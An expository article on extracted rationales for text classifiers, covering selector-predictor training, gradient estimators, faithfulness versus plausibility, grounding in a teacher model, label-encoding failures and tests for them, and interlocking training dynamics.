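# Grounding extracted rationales in the predictions of a teacher classifier

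## Extracted rationales and the classifier they refer to

Rationale extraction explains a classifier's output by pointing to the part of the input that supports it. That part, which may be a few words of a text or a few patches of an image, is the rationale. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained one neural network to pick words out of a text and a second network to predict from those words alone, and many later systems keep this design. Film reviews are a common test case, because each comes with a verdict and any reader can judge which words carry it. Take an invented review, nineteen words long, with the label "positive":

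> The plot is thin and the second half drags, but the two **leads are superb** and I **left smiling**.

The five words in bold are one possible rationale. A reader who saw only those words would guess the verdict correctly but would not learn that the plot is thin. Other choices would work about as well, probably including "superb" alone, and this freedom of choice causes much of the trouble with rationales.

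### Selector, mask and predictor

The review is a sequence of word vectors $x = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$, with one vector per word and $L = 19$. A mask $m = (m_1, \dots, m_L)$ has a 1 for every word to keep and a 0 for every word to drop. The rationale is the product $m \odot x$, which multiplies each word's vector by its mask entry, so dropped words become vectors of zeros. The selector takes all of $x$ as input and outputs either the mask or a probability of keeping each word, from which a mask can be sampled. The predictor, $f$, receives $m \odot x$ and outputs the prediction. Papers use different names for the two networks. Lei and colleagues call them the generator and the encoder. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) uses rationalizer and predictor, and Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use extractor and classifier.

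Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. The training data hold only texts and labels, so the selector has to learn from what its choices do to the predictor's error. Lei and colleagues gave each mask a cost:

$$C(m) = \|f(m \odot x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error against the true label $y$. The second counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the selection starts or stops, and so favours phrases over scattered words. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the expected loss over the masks that the selector draws. The error is squared because the original data were beer reviews with star ratings, scaled between 0 and 1. For classification, cross-entropy replaces the squared error, as in the restatement in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary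 Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019).

In the film review, the bold selection has five words and three breaks. A scattered selection such as "thin", "drags", "but", "superb", "smiling" also has five words, but seven breaks. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$, values in the range Lei and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.0033 for the bold selection and 0.0057 for the scattered one. Their best network reading whole beer reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087, so the penalties are of the same order as the prediction error and can trade off against it. Without the penalties, as Bastings and colleagues point out, nothing prevents the selector from keeping the entire text, and the system becomes an ordinary classifier.

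Fixed penalties make the rationale's length hard to control, and later versions often set a target length instead. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) penalise the squared gap between the number of selected words and a chosen share of the text. For most of their models on IMDB film reviews, that share was 10%, or about 26 of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The 2016 results were good by the measure then in use. In about a thousand of the beer reviews, annotators had marked which sentences concerned which aspect of the beer. When the selector kept 14% of the words to explain the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a baseline that picked words by their attention weights. For palate, the hardest of the three aspects tested, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. A joint model for all aspects also predicted ratings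 nearly as accurately from a small share of the words as from the full text.

These figures show that the words were on topic and sufficed for predicting the rating, but they do not connect the words to any other classifier. Lei and colleagues define a rationale as words that suffice to reach nearly the same prediction as the original input, which is a comparison with a full-text model, yet their training loss compares the prediction with the true rating. The two targets are the same where a full-text model would be right and differ where it would be wrong. If a full-text classifier classified the film review as negative because of "thin" and "drags", those two words would reproduce its prediction, but training on the true label would push the selector towards "superb".

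### Learning through a mask of zeros and ones

Neural networks learn by computing gradients, which measure how the cost would change if each parameter moved slightly, and adjusting the parameters to lower the cost. A mask of zeros and ones gives the selector no useful gradient. Suppose the selector gives "superb" a score of 0.70 and keeps every word that scores above 0.5. Raising the score to 0.71 leaves the mask unchanged, so the cost does not change and the gradient is zero. At exactly 0.5 the mask jumps and the gradient does not exist. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) describes the same difficulty for every model with a discrete intermediate step. Trying every mask is also impractical, because the nineteen-word review has $2^{19}$ of them, about half a million, and a 256-token review has roughly $10^{77}$.

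Lei and colleagues went round the obstacle by sampling, with a score-function estimate of the kind that Williams introduced in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Let $p(m \mid x)$ be the probability that the selector draws mask $m$, and $\theta$ the selector's parameters. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_m p(m \mid x)\, C(m) = \sum_m C(m)\, \nabla_\theta\, p(m \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[\, C(m)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(m \mid x)\, \big]$$

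where the last step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. The cost is now a plain number that multiplies the gradient of a log-probability, and nobody has to differentiate it with respect to the mask. It is enough to draw a few masks, compute the cost of each and average. If one draw keeps "superb" and costs 0.01, and another keeps "second half" and costs 0.30, the update pushes down the probability of the second much harder, and the better masks gain what it loses.

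The weakness is that a whole mask gets a single number. A draw that keeps "superb" and "the" credits both words equally, and it takes many more draws to find out that "the" contributed nothing. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that such estimates are correct on average but have high variance, which grows in proportion to the number of choices in the sample. Subtracting a baseline from each draw's number helps somewhat.

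Their own remedy, the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, replaces the hard choice with a soft one during training. For a word that the selector would keep with probability $p_t$, it computes

$$\tilde m_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + G_1 - G_0}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $G_1$ and $G_0$ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature. (This is the case of two options, keep or drop; the general formula covers any number.) Rounding $\tilde m_t$ to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a genuine draw with probability $p_t$. Unrounded, it is a smooth function of $p_t$, and a gradient can pass through it.

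The temperature $\tau$ controls how soft the choice is. If $p_t = 0.8$ and the two noise terms cancel, the mask value is 0.57 at $\tau = 5$, 0.80 at $\tau = 1$, and within a millionth of 1 at $\tau = 0.1$. Lowering the temperature makes the mask sharper but the gradients less steady, so the usual practice is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Dai and Goebel lower it from 5 to 0.1.

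If a soft mask gives "thin" a value of 0.4, the predictor still receives a fainter version of the word, so we can't say the prediction came from the highlighted words alone. Many systems therefore use the straight-through variant, in which the predictor receives the rounded mask but the gradient is computed as if it had received the soft one. This mismatch makes the gradient slightly wrong, but it seems to do little harm. When Jang and colleagues trained networks with on-off units to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, the test loss was 72.0 with the score-function estimate, 58.5 with the relaxation and 59.3 with the straight-through variant.

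That task has nothing to do with rationales, but the choice of method seems to matter for rationales too. Bastings and colleagues devised HardKuma, a distribution whose draws are often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but which still lets gradients through. On the palate ratings, 89.8% of the words it selected were in the right sentences, compared with 80.5% for their re-run of the 2016 method, with both selecting 7% of the text. They also changed how the penalties work, so the gradients may not explain all of the improvement. Still, which words are highlighted depends partly on how well the search went.

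*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) avoids discrete draws by letting the mask take any value between 0 and 1. It blends each feature with a random value of the same feature from elsewhere in the data, so a feature with a low mask value becomes mostly noise, whereas the older design would have replaced it with zero.

### Explaining a classifier, or building one that explains itself

A selector and predictor trained as above form a new classifier with an explanation built in. Post-hoc methods instead explain a classifier that already exists. Typically, they score each word's contribution to the model's output, for instance from gradients or attention weights, and use the top few words as the rationale. Chrysostomou and Aletras compare the two approaches. A classifier explained post hoc has read the full text, while one with a built-in explanation has only ever seen rationales.

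An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on separating the two. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation convinces the judge but misdescribes the model, it may be worse than no explanation. The paper also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. The beer-review percentages above measure plausibility, because they compare the selected words with sentences that people had marked.

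Built-in explanations have a claim to faithfulness because a predictor that receives only five words must base its prediction on those words. Dai and Goebel write that the design guarantees this. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against trusting such guarantees and want built-in explanations to face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Their caution seems right, because the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector has read the whole review and can in principle decide the class itself, then signal it through its choice of words (label encoding). Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to the new classifier, so a hospital or court that already runs a full-text classifier would learn nothing about its existing system.

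Architecture does not separate the traditions, because a selector can also learn to explain a finished model, as Chen, Song and colleagues showed in *Learning to Explain* (2018). They first trained a convolutional network on IMDB reviews to about 90% accuracy. Then they trained a selector to keep ten words per review, and a second network to reproduce, from those words, the class probabilities that the finished model had given to the full text. This second stage did not use the true labels. With all but the ten selected words blanked out, the original model gave the same class as for the full review in over 90% of cases. Human judges who saw only the ten words agreed with the model's class for 84.4% of the reviews.

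Because the target was the model's output, the method could also explain the model's errors. In one printed example, the model classed a hostile review of a Bollywood film as positive, and the highlighted words are meant to show why. A selector trained on true labels is not trained to find such words. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one.

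Recent work extends the post-hoc approach. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) freezes a trained classifier of microscope slides and trains only a small selector, by running both the kept and the dropped parts of a slide back through the classifier. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) looks for masks that explain an existing model faithfully and resemble the rationales people would give.

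### The reference classifier as a third party

Combining the two traditions adds a third network to the selector and predictor. This reference classifier is trained on whole inputs and usually frozen, and the rationale is meant to explain its decisions. It reads all nineteen words of the film review and gives, say, a probability of 0.85 to "positive". When its outputs help to train the other two networks, it is their teacher, and the selector and predictor together are the student.

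The simplest form of such help is distillation, which trains a student to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, either alone or along with the true labels. These probabilities carry more information than the labels. For example, a teacher's output of 0.85 indicates that a review is probably positive, with some doubt, while the label is only "positive".

The technique comes from model compression. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) uses it to transfer what a cumbersome model has learned to a smaller one. It raises the temperature to soften the teacher's probabilities and trains the smaller model on a weighted average of two losses, one for the teacher's outputs and one for the true labels. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives the usual reason for the softening: trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class, which obscures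 what else they have learned. A 2021 survey, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, describes a rationale model trained to match the prediction from the rationale to the prediction from the full input, and likens this to distillation.

The word "teacher" does not always mean a full-text classifier. In Dai and Goebel's system, the teacher is a selector and predictor like the student, but larger, and the student learns from both its word choices and its predictions. The aim is to make the small student more accurate, not to explain a full-text model.

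Calling a rationale faithful is ambiguous unless we specify which of the three networks it is faithful to. "Leads are superb" and "left smiling" may fully explain the predictor's output, since the predictor received nothing else. The reference classifier also received "thin", "drags" and "but", so its output of 0.85 may depend on different words.

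## What it means for a rationale to be grounded in a model's reasoning

Someone who calls a rationale an explanation of the teacher may mean any of four things. Let $h$ be the teacher, with $f$, $x$ and $m$ standing for the predictor, text and mask as before. In rising order of strength, the claims are:

- Rationale-only prediction: the student computes its class as $f(m \odot x)$, so the predictor receives the selected words and nothing else.
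- Agreement: the class that $f$ gives to the rationale is the class that $h$ gives to the whole text.
- Grounding: the selected words are the ones on which $h(x)$ depends.
- Shared computation: student and teacher get from those words to the class by the same internal steps.

The claims are ordered by how much we would learn about the teacher if each were true. A later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, there would be grounding without agreement if a rationale contained exactly the teacher's evidence but a badly trained predictor drew the wrong class from it. More importantly, no claim implies the one after it, and it is easy to establish an early claim and then assume a later one.

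### A review with two cues

Take another invented film review:

> An **excellent** cast and a script to match. **Five stars.**

Suppose the teacher's log-odds for "positive" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to that of "negative") are 2 if the review contains "excellent" and −2 if it does not. The probability of "positive" is then 0.88 with the word and 0.12 without it, and no other word affects the prediction. The student's selector instead keeps "five stars" wherever the phrase appears, and its predictor outputs "positive" if it receives that phrase and "negative" if it doesn't.

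The teacher and the student both classify the review as positive, and the student does so from the words "five stars" alone. Deleting "five stars" leaves the teacher's output at 0.88, whereas deleting "excellent" lowers it to 0.12. The rationale correctly explains the student's prediction but contains none of the evidence the teacher used.

Checking more reviews may not expose the problem. Suppose 480 out of 1,000 reviews contain both cues, 480 contain neither, 20 contain only "excellent" and 20 contain only "five stars". The student and teacher agree on 960 reviews, or 96%. Yet in all 500 reviews that the student classifies as positive, the rationale is a phrase that has no effect on the teacher. If the two cues always appeared together, agreement would be 100%, but the phrase would still have no effect on the teacher.

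For the 20 reviews with only "excellent", the predictor uses only the rationale but predicts "negative" where the teacher predicts "positive". Predicting from the rationale alone therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with the teacher.

A rationale can be grounded in the teacher even if the student and teacher work differently. If the student had a better selector, one that keeps "excellent", and a predictor that outputs "positive" whenever it receives that word, its rationale for the review above would be grounded in the teacher. This would remain true if the teacher gave no weight to "excellent" after the words "far from", because the rationale would still contain the one word that matters in that review. The two models would differ, however, in how they process a review containing "far from excellent".

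Grounding is less clear-cut when the evidence is redundant. If a teacher's log-odds are 2 when either cue is present, deleting only "excellent" or only "five stars" leaves its output at 0.88, while deleting both lowers it to 0.12. "Five stars" is enough to produce the teacher's output when everything else is gone (sufficiency), but removing it alone makes no difference (comprehensiveness). The phrase is therefore one adequate reason for the prediction but an incomplete statement of the evidence. For the original teacher, it is neither an adequate reason nor a complete statement.

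Even exact agreement with a teacher's predictions does not ensure that a rationale reflects the teacher's reasoning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes surrogates (simpler models that stand in for a teacher) that approximate the teacher from surrogates that must reproduce it exactly, with $g(x) = h(x)$ for every $x$ in some domain. If the domain includes reviews with words deleted, an exact surrogate responds to every deletion just as the teacher does, and the two-cue problem disappears for a surrogate that reads the whole text. It remains for a selector and predictor, because label encoding is still possible. If the selector kept "an" for positive reviews and "a" for negative ones, the student would match the teacher on every review containing both words, but the rationale would not explain the prediction. Exact equality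 also does not determine the internal steps, since one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table.

### Agreement and evidence in real models

Something like the artificial two-cue review also occurs in large language models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can be used to explain a closed one. They ran eleven models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and recorded each model's log-odds for its answer. Then they removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Models that gave similar answers often depended on different sentences. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 between the log-odds but only 0.451 between the effects of removing sentences.

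Much of the similarity in the log-odds came from both models knowing the right answer. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 among questions whose answer was "true" and 0.35 among those whose answer was "false". Where both models of a pair answered correctly, agreement on the evidence could exceed agreement on confidence. So the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 probably overstates how often models reach the same confidence for different reasons, but it still shows that one can't infer a model's evidence from another model's matching answers.

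Two models can look alike on an internal measurement that has little to do with what drives their answers. Chlenski and colleagues also compared attention weights, which set how much each position in a text contributes to the processing of the others. Among the open models, the median squared correlation between two models' attention scores was 0.904. But one model's attention scores explained almost none of how removing sentences affected another model, with a median of 0.005. Evidence for shared computation therefore has to concern steps that affect the output.

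### Faithful to which model?

Requiring an explanation to reflect a model's reasoning doesn't define what a reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests researchers were using by 2020 and found three assumptions behind them, which they described without defending.

The Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions, and an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model it explains.

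The two-cue review is a counterexample to the assumption, at least on data where the cues always appear together. On that data, teacher and student make the same predictions for different reasons. A method that reported "excellent" for the teacher and "five stars" for the student would be right about both, yet by the corollary about differing explanations it would be judged faulty. The assumption is more plausible if "the same predictions" covers every possible input, because the two models would make different predictions on reviews with one cue deleted, but few people test a student that thoroughly.

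The corollary about differing decisions still holds, but only as a one-way test. If the student's class differs from the teacher's, something is wrong with the student as an account of the teacher, but we learn rather little from a match, because we would see one with either cue.

The other two assumptions do not fit the teacher that accepts either cue. The Prediction Assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Deleting "excellent" barely changes the review or the output, but the prediction then rests entirely on "five stars". The Linearity Assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Tests that delete words from the input rely on this assumption. For this teacher the contributions are not independent, because deleting "excellent" matters only if "five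 stars" is already gone.

The tests can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so they suggest asking for which models and tasks, or for which regions of the input, an explanation is faithful enough to use. In the example, a student with the better selector explains the teacher faithfully enough on reviews that contain only "excellent", but not on phrases such as "far from excellent".

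All these tests compare an explanation with a particular model, so the result can change with the model. In the original example, "five stars" is faithful to the predictor. It is also faithful to the student as a whole, because the selector looks only for that phrase, though it might not be if the selector followed a more complicated rule. It is not faithful to the teacher. Grounding means faithfulness to the teacher, and showing that a rationale is faithful to the predictor does not help establish that it is grounded.

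In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness vague and incomplete, and restate it as accurately attributing causes to the model. They add that people read highlighted words as though a person had chosen them, which may not match how the model arrived at them. The causal wording suits grounding because it focuses on what happens to the teacher's output when the words change.

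In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, Sun (2026) still defines faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg do, and notes that researchers can test it only through proxies because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Some of these proxies may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the same internal computation produced the answer and the explanation. When Sun trained models to score better on one measure of faithfulness for written reasoning, the gains did not reliably carry over to other measures.

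A rationale can help people without being grounded in the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

### Who makes the decision

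A rationale should be faithful to the model in use. Suppose a hospital's existing classifier, the teacher, assigns billing codes to patient records, and an auditor asks why a particular record received its code. The rationale should be grounded in the teacher's prediction because the teacher assigned the code. A sentence that the teacher did not use is the wrong answer, even if a doctor would consider it an excellent reason for the code.

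Now suppose the hospital replaces the classifier with the student. The teacher's predictions are no longer used after training, so the rationale has to be faithful to the student, and the student has to be accurate. If the student's predictions differ from the teacher's wherever the teacher was wrong, that is an improvement here, though it would be a defect in the audit.

In practice, the model that needs explaining often already exists. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues observe in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that companies, including those in insurance and lending, mostly explain models after training because they usually lack the expertise to develop custom interpretable ones.

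Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, considered both uses for the same student. They used 47,724 hospital discharge summaries, each labelled with some of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. One of their three teachers was DR-CAML, a neural network with an attention mechanism for each code. As the student, they trained a separate linear regression for each code, which gives each word in the summary a fixed weight and ignores word order. They trained each regression to predict the teacher's probability for its code, without using the true codes.

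The student's predictions on unseen summaries followed DR-CAML's closely, with a rank correlation of 0.794, compared with 0.036 for a logistic regression trained on the true codes. But a model can also match a teacher without having learned anything from it. The same logistic regression reproduced the yes-or-no decisions of HAN, another teacher, better than HAN's own student did on micro-averaged F1 (0.511 against 0.454), although the student did better on other measures.

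This student reads the whole summary, so its predictions are not based on the rationale alone. The researchers extracted a rationale afterwards by finding the four consecutive words with the highest average weight and adding five words on either side. For the code "foreign body in main bronchus", the student's and teacher's passages were almost the same, and both described a bronchoscopy and a mucus plug. For a code for major depression, the teacher's passage mentioned a suicide attempt and depression, while the student's mentioned that the patient had been "evaluated by psychiatry" and would be transferred.

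Wood-Doughty and colleagues chose the depression case as one where the two passages differ most, so it is not typical. It is also unclear which passage better reflects the teacher's reasoning. The teacher's passage comes from its attention weights, and researchers have long disputed whether such weights explain a prediction. Deleting each passage and rerunning DR-CAML would be a more direct test. The study instead judged faithfulness by comparing outputs, which gives evidence of agreement but leaves open whether the rationale is grounded in the teacher's reasoning.

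The study recommends checking that the student and teacher agree on a case before using the student to explain a high-stakes prediction. This check is sensible because a student that disagrees with the teacher is a poor guide to its prediction, but the two-cue review would still pass.

The same student does less well as a replacement for the teacher. Of the eight codes that DR-CAML scored highest for each summary, 70.1% were correct, compared with 48.3% for the student and 54.1% for the plain logistic regression. The student beat the regression on several other measures, but a hospital that wanted an interpretable model to assign a short list of codes might do better to train one directly on the true codes.

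*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found a similar split in a much simpler setting. A neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an $R^2$ of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. A linear model trained to imitate the network matched its outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but reached only 0.67 on the actual costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. The imitation was therefore good as an audit of the network, but the worst of the three models as a replacement for it. The two standards can also vary independently. On Californian house prices, the imitation matched its network about equally well in middle-income and high-income districts, yet it predicted prices less accurately than the network in middle-income districts and more accurately in high-income ones.

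Audits are a clear case where the explanation must describe the original model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried clinical models that contained planted flaws and built a surrogate of each. Its surrogates differed from the audited models by 0.126 in log-odds on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's. The fit was worst for neural networks, at 0.269. A surrogate that corrected a planted flaw might predict patients' outcomes better, but it would hide the flaw the audit was meant to find.

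### Other things that "grounded" can mean

Many recent papers use "grounded" without reference to a teacher classifier, often to mean that an explanation can be traced to the source text. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extracts sentences word for word from investigators' reports, so that an expert can check each one against the original. The system's teachers are three large language models that vote on which sentences are evidence of, for example, injection equipment at the scene. A smaller model learns from their votes to pick sentences, and a separate classifier predicts whether the death was an overdose.

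The best version of that classifier receives the whole report along with the extracted sentences. It scored 0.831 (macro-averaged F1, where 1 is perfect), while the same model scored 0.765 with the sentences alone. The best version's predictions are therefore not based on the rationale alone, and an extracted sentence can be genuine and relevant without influencing them. In one case, the extracted sentences mentioned a cut straw, a loose pill and powder that looked like crushed pills, along with the family's denial that the dead person used drugs. The classifier wrongly predicted that the death was not an overdose.

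For models that handle images, "grounded" often means that the image supports the explanation's claims. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether an image was persuasive and why. Its "rationales" are written arguments rather than parts of the input. Training four models on rationales from larger models raised the average share of their rationales that an automated judge considered grounded in the image from 61.5% to 79.3%. The judge had a balanced accuracy of about 80% against human annotators, and its errors mostly came from being too strict.

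Lee and colleagues also edited the images to weaken the evidence each rationale cited, then checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. Confidence dropped most often in the models that had received no training. The trained models described the images more accurately, but their answers were somewhat less likely to depend on what they described. This image-editing test is much closer to what grounding means for extracted rationales, although it concerns the model's own answer rather than a teacher's.

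In a third sense, an explanation is grounded if it is derived from a written reasoning trace. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained language models to imitate simple classifiers such as decision trees. The model first writes a short coded sequence of intermediate decisions. It then produces an answer and an explanation from that sequence, without using either to produce the other, so it can't make up an explanation to fit the answer.

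Cahlik and colleagues measured how often the class stated at the end of the explanation matched the model's answer. When the task was to imitate a logistic regression, the rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 47%, about chance, to 99.5% once the model wrote the sequence first. But this measure only compares two outputs of the same model, and a match is easy to get. The sequence can already contain the final class, and the researchers observed that models often copied values from it, so an explanation could misstate every intermediate step and still count as a match.

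## How training on labels alone detaches rationales from reasoning

The 2016 training loss is low when a student predicts the true label from a few words that sit close together. It does not depend on what the words mean or how a classifier of whole texts would use them, so a student can reach a low loss with rationales that explain very little. The selector may work out the class itself and signal it through its choice of words, or training may get stuck on words that are genuine but weak evidence.

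### A verdict hidden in punctuation

Suppose every film review in a dataset contains commas and full stops, half the reviews are positive, and the selector can classify 92% of them correctly from the full text. Training could lead it to keep a single comma when it classifies a review as positive and a single full stop when it classifies one as negative. The predictor then receives only a comma or a full stop, and learns to output "positive" for a comma and "negative" for a full stop. The student is 92% accurate, and its predictor uses nothing outside the rationale. But the rationale for the review with the superb leads is a comma, which the review would have contained even if it had been negative.

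The penalties for length and scatter worsen the problem by favouring the comma. If punctuation marks count as tokens, the selection "leads are superb" and "left smiling" has four breaks instead of three, because a full stop now follows "smiling". With the same weights as before, its penalty is 0.0039, while the comma's is 0.0015. The prediction error may favour the comma too, because five words won't always be enough to judge a review, whereas the comma conveys a verdict based on the whole text.

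Jacovi and Goldberg call such rationales Trojan explanations. The selector could also encode the label without punctuation, by keeping words from the start of positive reviews and the end of negative ones, or by varying how many words it keeps.

They also describe a subtler failure, the dominant selector, in which the words can keep their ordinary meaning. The selector classifies the film review itself, then passes on "superb" if the result is positive or "drags" if it is negative. The predictor interprets either word correctly, but the rationale does not show how the selector weighed the slow second half.

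In almost any classification task, the selector can encode the class in the mask. Jethani and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this is possible whenever there are at least as many input features as classes. Ellinson and colleagues explain that a rationale can also omit words that determine which evidence matters. Suppose a horror film is judged by how scary it is and a comedy by how funny it is. If the selector picks words about scares, the predictor can already infer that the selector took the film for horror. The length penalty therefore favours dropping the word "horror".

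*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early remedy that discourages codes. It added an adversary, a third network that predicts the class from the words left out, and trained the selector to leave it no useful words. If the selector keeps only a comma as a code for the class, the adversary can still predict the class from "superb". The adversary doesn't rule out such codes, but it pushes the selector to keep the informative words as well.

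### A test for hidden signals

A code works only between networks that have learned it together. Holvoet (2025) used this fact in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, to define a degree of unfaithfulness. Let $h$ be a classifier that learned from whole texts, separately from the student. Both $h$ and the student's predictor $f$ receive the student's rationales, and the degree of unfaithfulness is the gap between their accuracies on the true labels:

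$$u = \mathrm{acc}\big(f(m \odot x)\big) - \mathrm{acc}\big(h(m \odot x)\big)$$

In the punctuation example, $f$ is right 92% of the time and $h$ is right about half the time when given only a comma or full stop, so $u$ is about 0.42.

Holvoet looked for codes in FEVER, a dataset that pairs short claims with Wikipedia passages that support or refute them. BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, classified 92% of test examples correctly after training on both parts but only 56% after training on the passages alone, so the claim is essential. The student used one BERT model as selector and another as predictor, and kept 10% or 20% of the tokens.

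Holvoet then penalised the selector for each claim token it kept. If the predictor worked from the meaning of the rationale, its accuracy should have dropped to around 56%. The best students kept none of the claim and still scored 80% with the shorter rationales and 78% with the longer ones. The full-text BERT scored 49% on the same kind of rationale, no better than guessing. For one claim about the province of Papua, the student predicted the correct label from a rationale that was little more than "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia" repeated several times.

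That experiment forced the selector away from the claim, but some students learned to signal the class without that pressure. Holvoet trained seven students at each rationale length with no penalty on the claim, changing only the random seed. They selected from 2% to 94% of the claim. With the shorter rationales, four of the seven had a $u$ of 0.27 or more. The worst kept 2% of the claim and had a $u$ of 0.36, while the best kept 90% and had a $u$ of 0.03. Their validation accuracies were too close to reveal much difference (85% and 87%), though their test accuracies were further apart (75% and 84%).

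Holvoet could not work out what the code was, and suspects that it lies in the mask rather than in the words.

A high $u$ doesn't necessarily indicate a code, since a classifier trained on whole texts may do badly on fragments. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the full-text BERT scored as high as 88% on the longer rationales of some students. A low $u$ doesn't rule out a dominant selector, which would also have a low $u$ because any competent classifier treats "superb" as praise.

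The thesis also turns the test into a training loss, which already uses the frozen classifier $h$ as a simple teacher. For each rationale, the loss is the squared difference between the outputs of $f$ and $h$ before they are converted to probabilities. If the selector keeps a comma and $f$ outputs a confident "positive", $h$ will not match it, and the difference increases the student's loss.

With the extra loss, the average $u$ fell from 0.21 to 0.08 for the shorter rationales and from 0.11 to 0.03 for the longer ones. Part of this drop is expected, because the loss directly targets the gap that $u$ measures. The fact that all ten students trained with the loss kept at least 59% of the claim is better evidence of its effect. Holvoet describes accuracy as similar with and without the loss, but the individual runs suggest that it hurts accuracy for short rationales, where the test average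 fell from 79% to 74%. For the longer rationales, the average rose from 85% to 86%.

The thesis covers one architecture and two datasets, and the signs of encoding were weaker on the second dataset, MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Holvoet suggests trying a less capable selector, since a network that can't classify the text can't encode the class in its selection.

### How early choices lock in

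Training can also go wrong without any code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, start from a text with two sentences, A and B, of which the selector must keep one. Sentence A is the better guide to the label. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to keep B. The predictor learns to use B and stays bad at using A. When the selector tries A, the predictor makes a large error, and the update pushes the selector back to B, which gives the predictor still more practice on B. They call this interlocking, and illustrate it with a table of losses:

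| | Predictor fitted to A | Predictor fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps B | 20 | 2 |

From the bottom right corner, changing only the selector raises the loss from 2 to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. The best combination has a loss of 1, but reaching it requires changing both networks at the same time.

The general argument concerns the shape of the loss. Let $\pi$ be the selector's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible selection, and let $\phi$ be the predictor's parameters. Write $L(\pi, \phi)$ for the expected loss and $L^*(\pi)$ for the loss once the predictor has adapted fully to $\pi$. Now blend two policies, using $\pi_1$ with probability $\beta$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, and let $\phi_\beta$ be the best predictor for the blend. Then

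$$L^*\big(\beta\pi_1 + (1-\beta)\pi_2\big) = \beta L(\pi_1, \phi_\beta) + (1-\beta) L(\pi_2, \phi_\beta) \ \ge\ \beta L^*(\pi_1) + (1-\beta) L^*(\pi_2)$$

The equality holds because, for a fixed predictor, the expected loss is an average over selections. The inequality holds because a single predictor used for both policies cannot achieve a lower loss on either one than the best predictor for that policy. So $L^*$ is concave, meaning that between any two policies its curve lies on or above the straight line joining its values at those policies.

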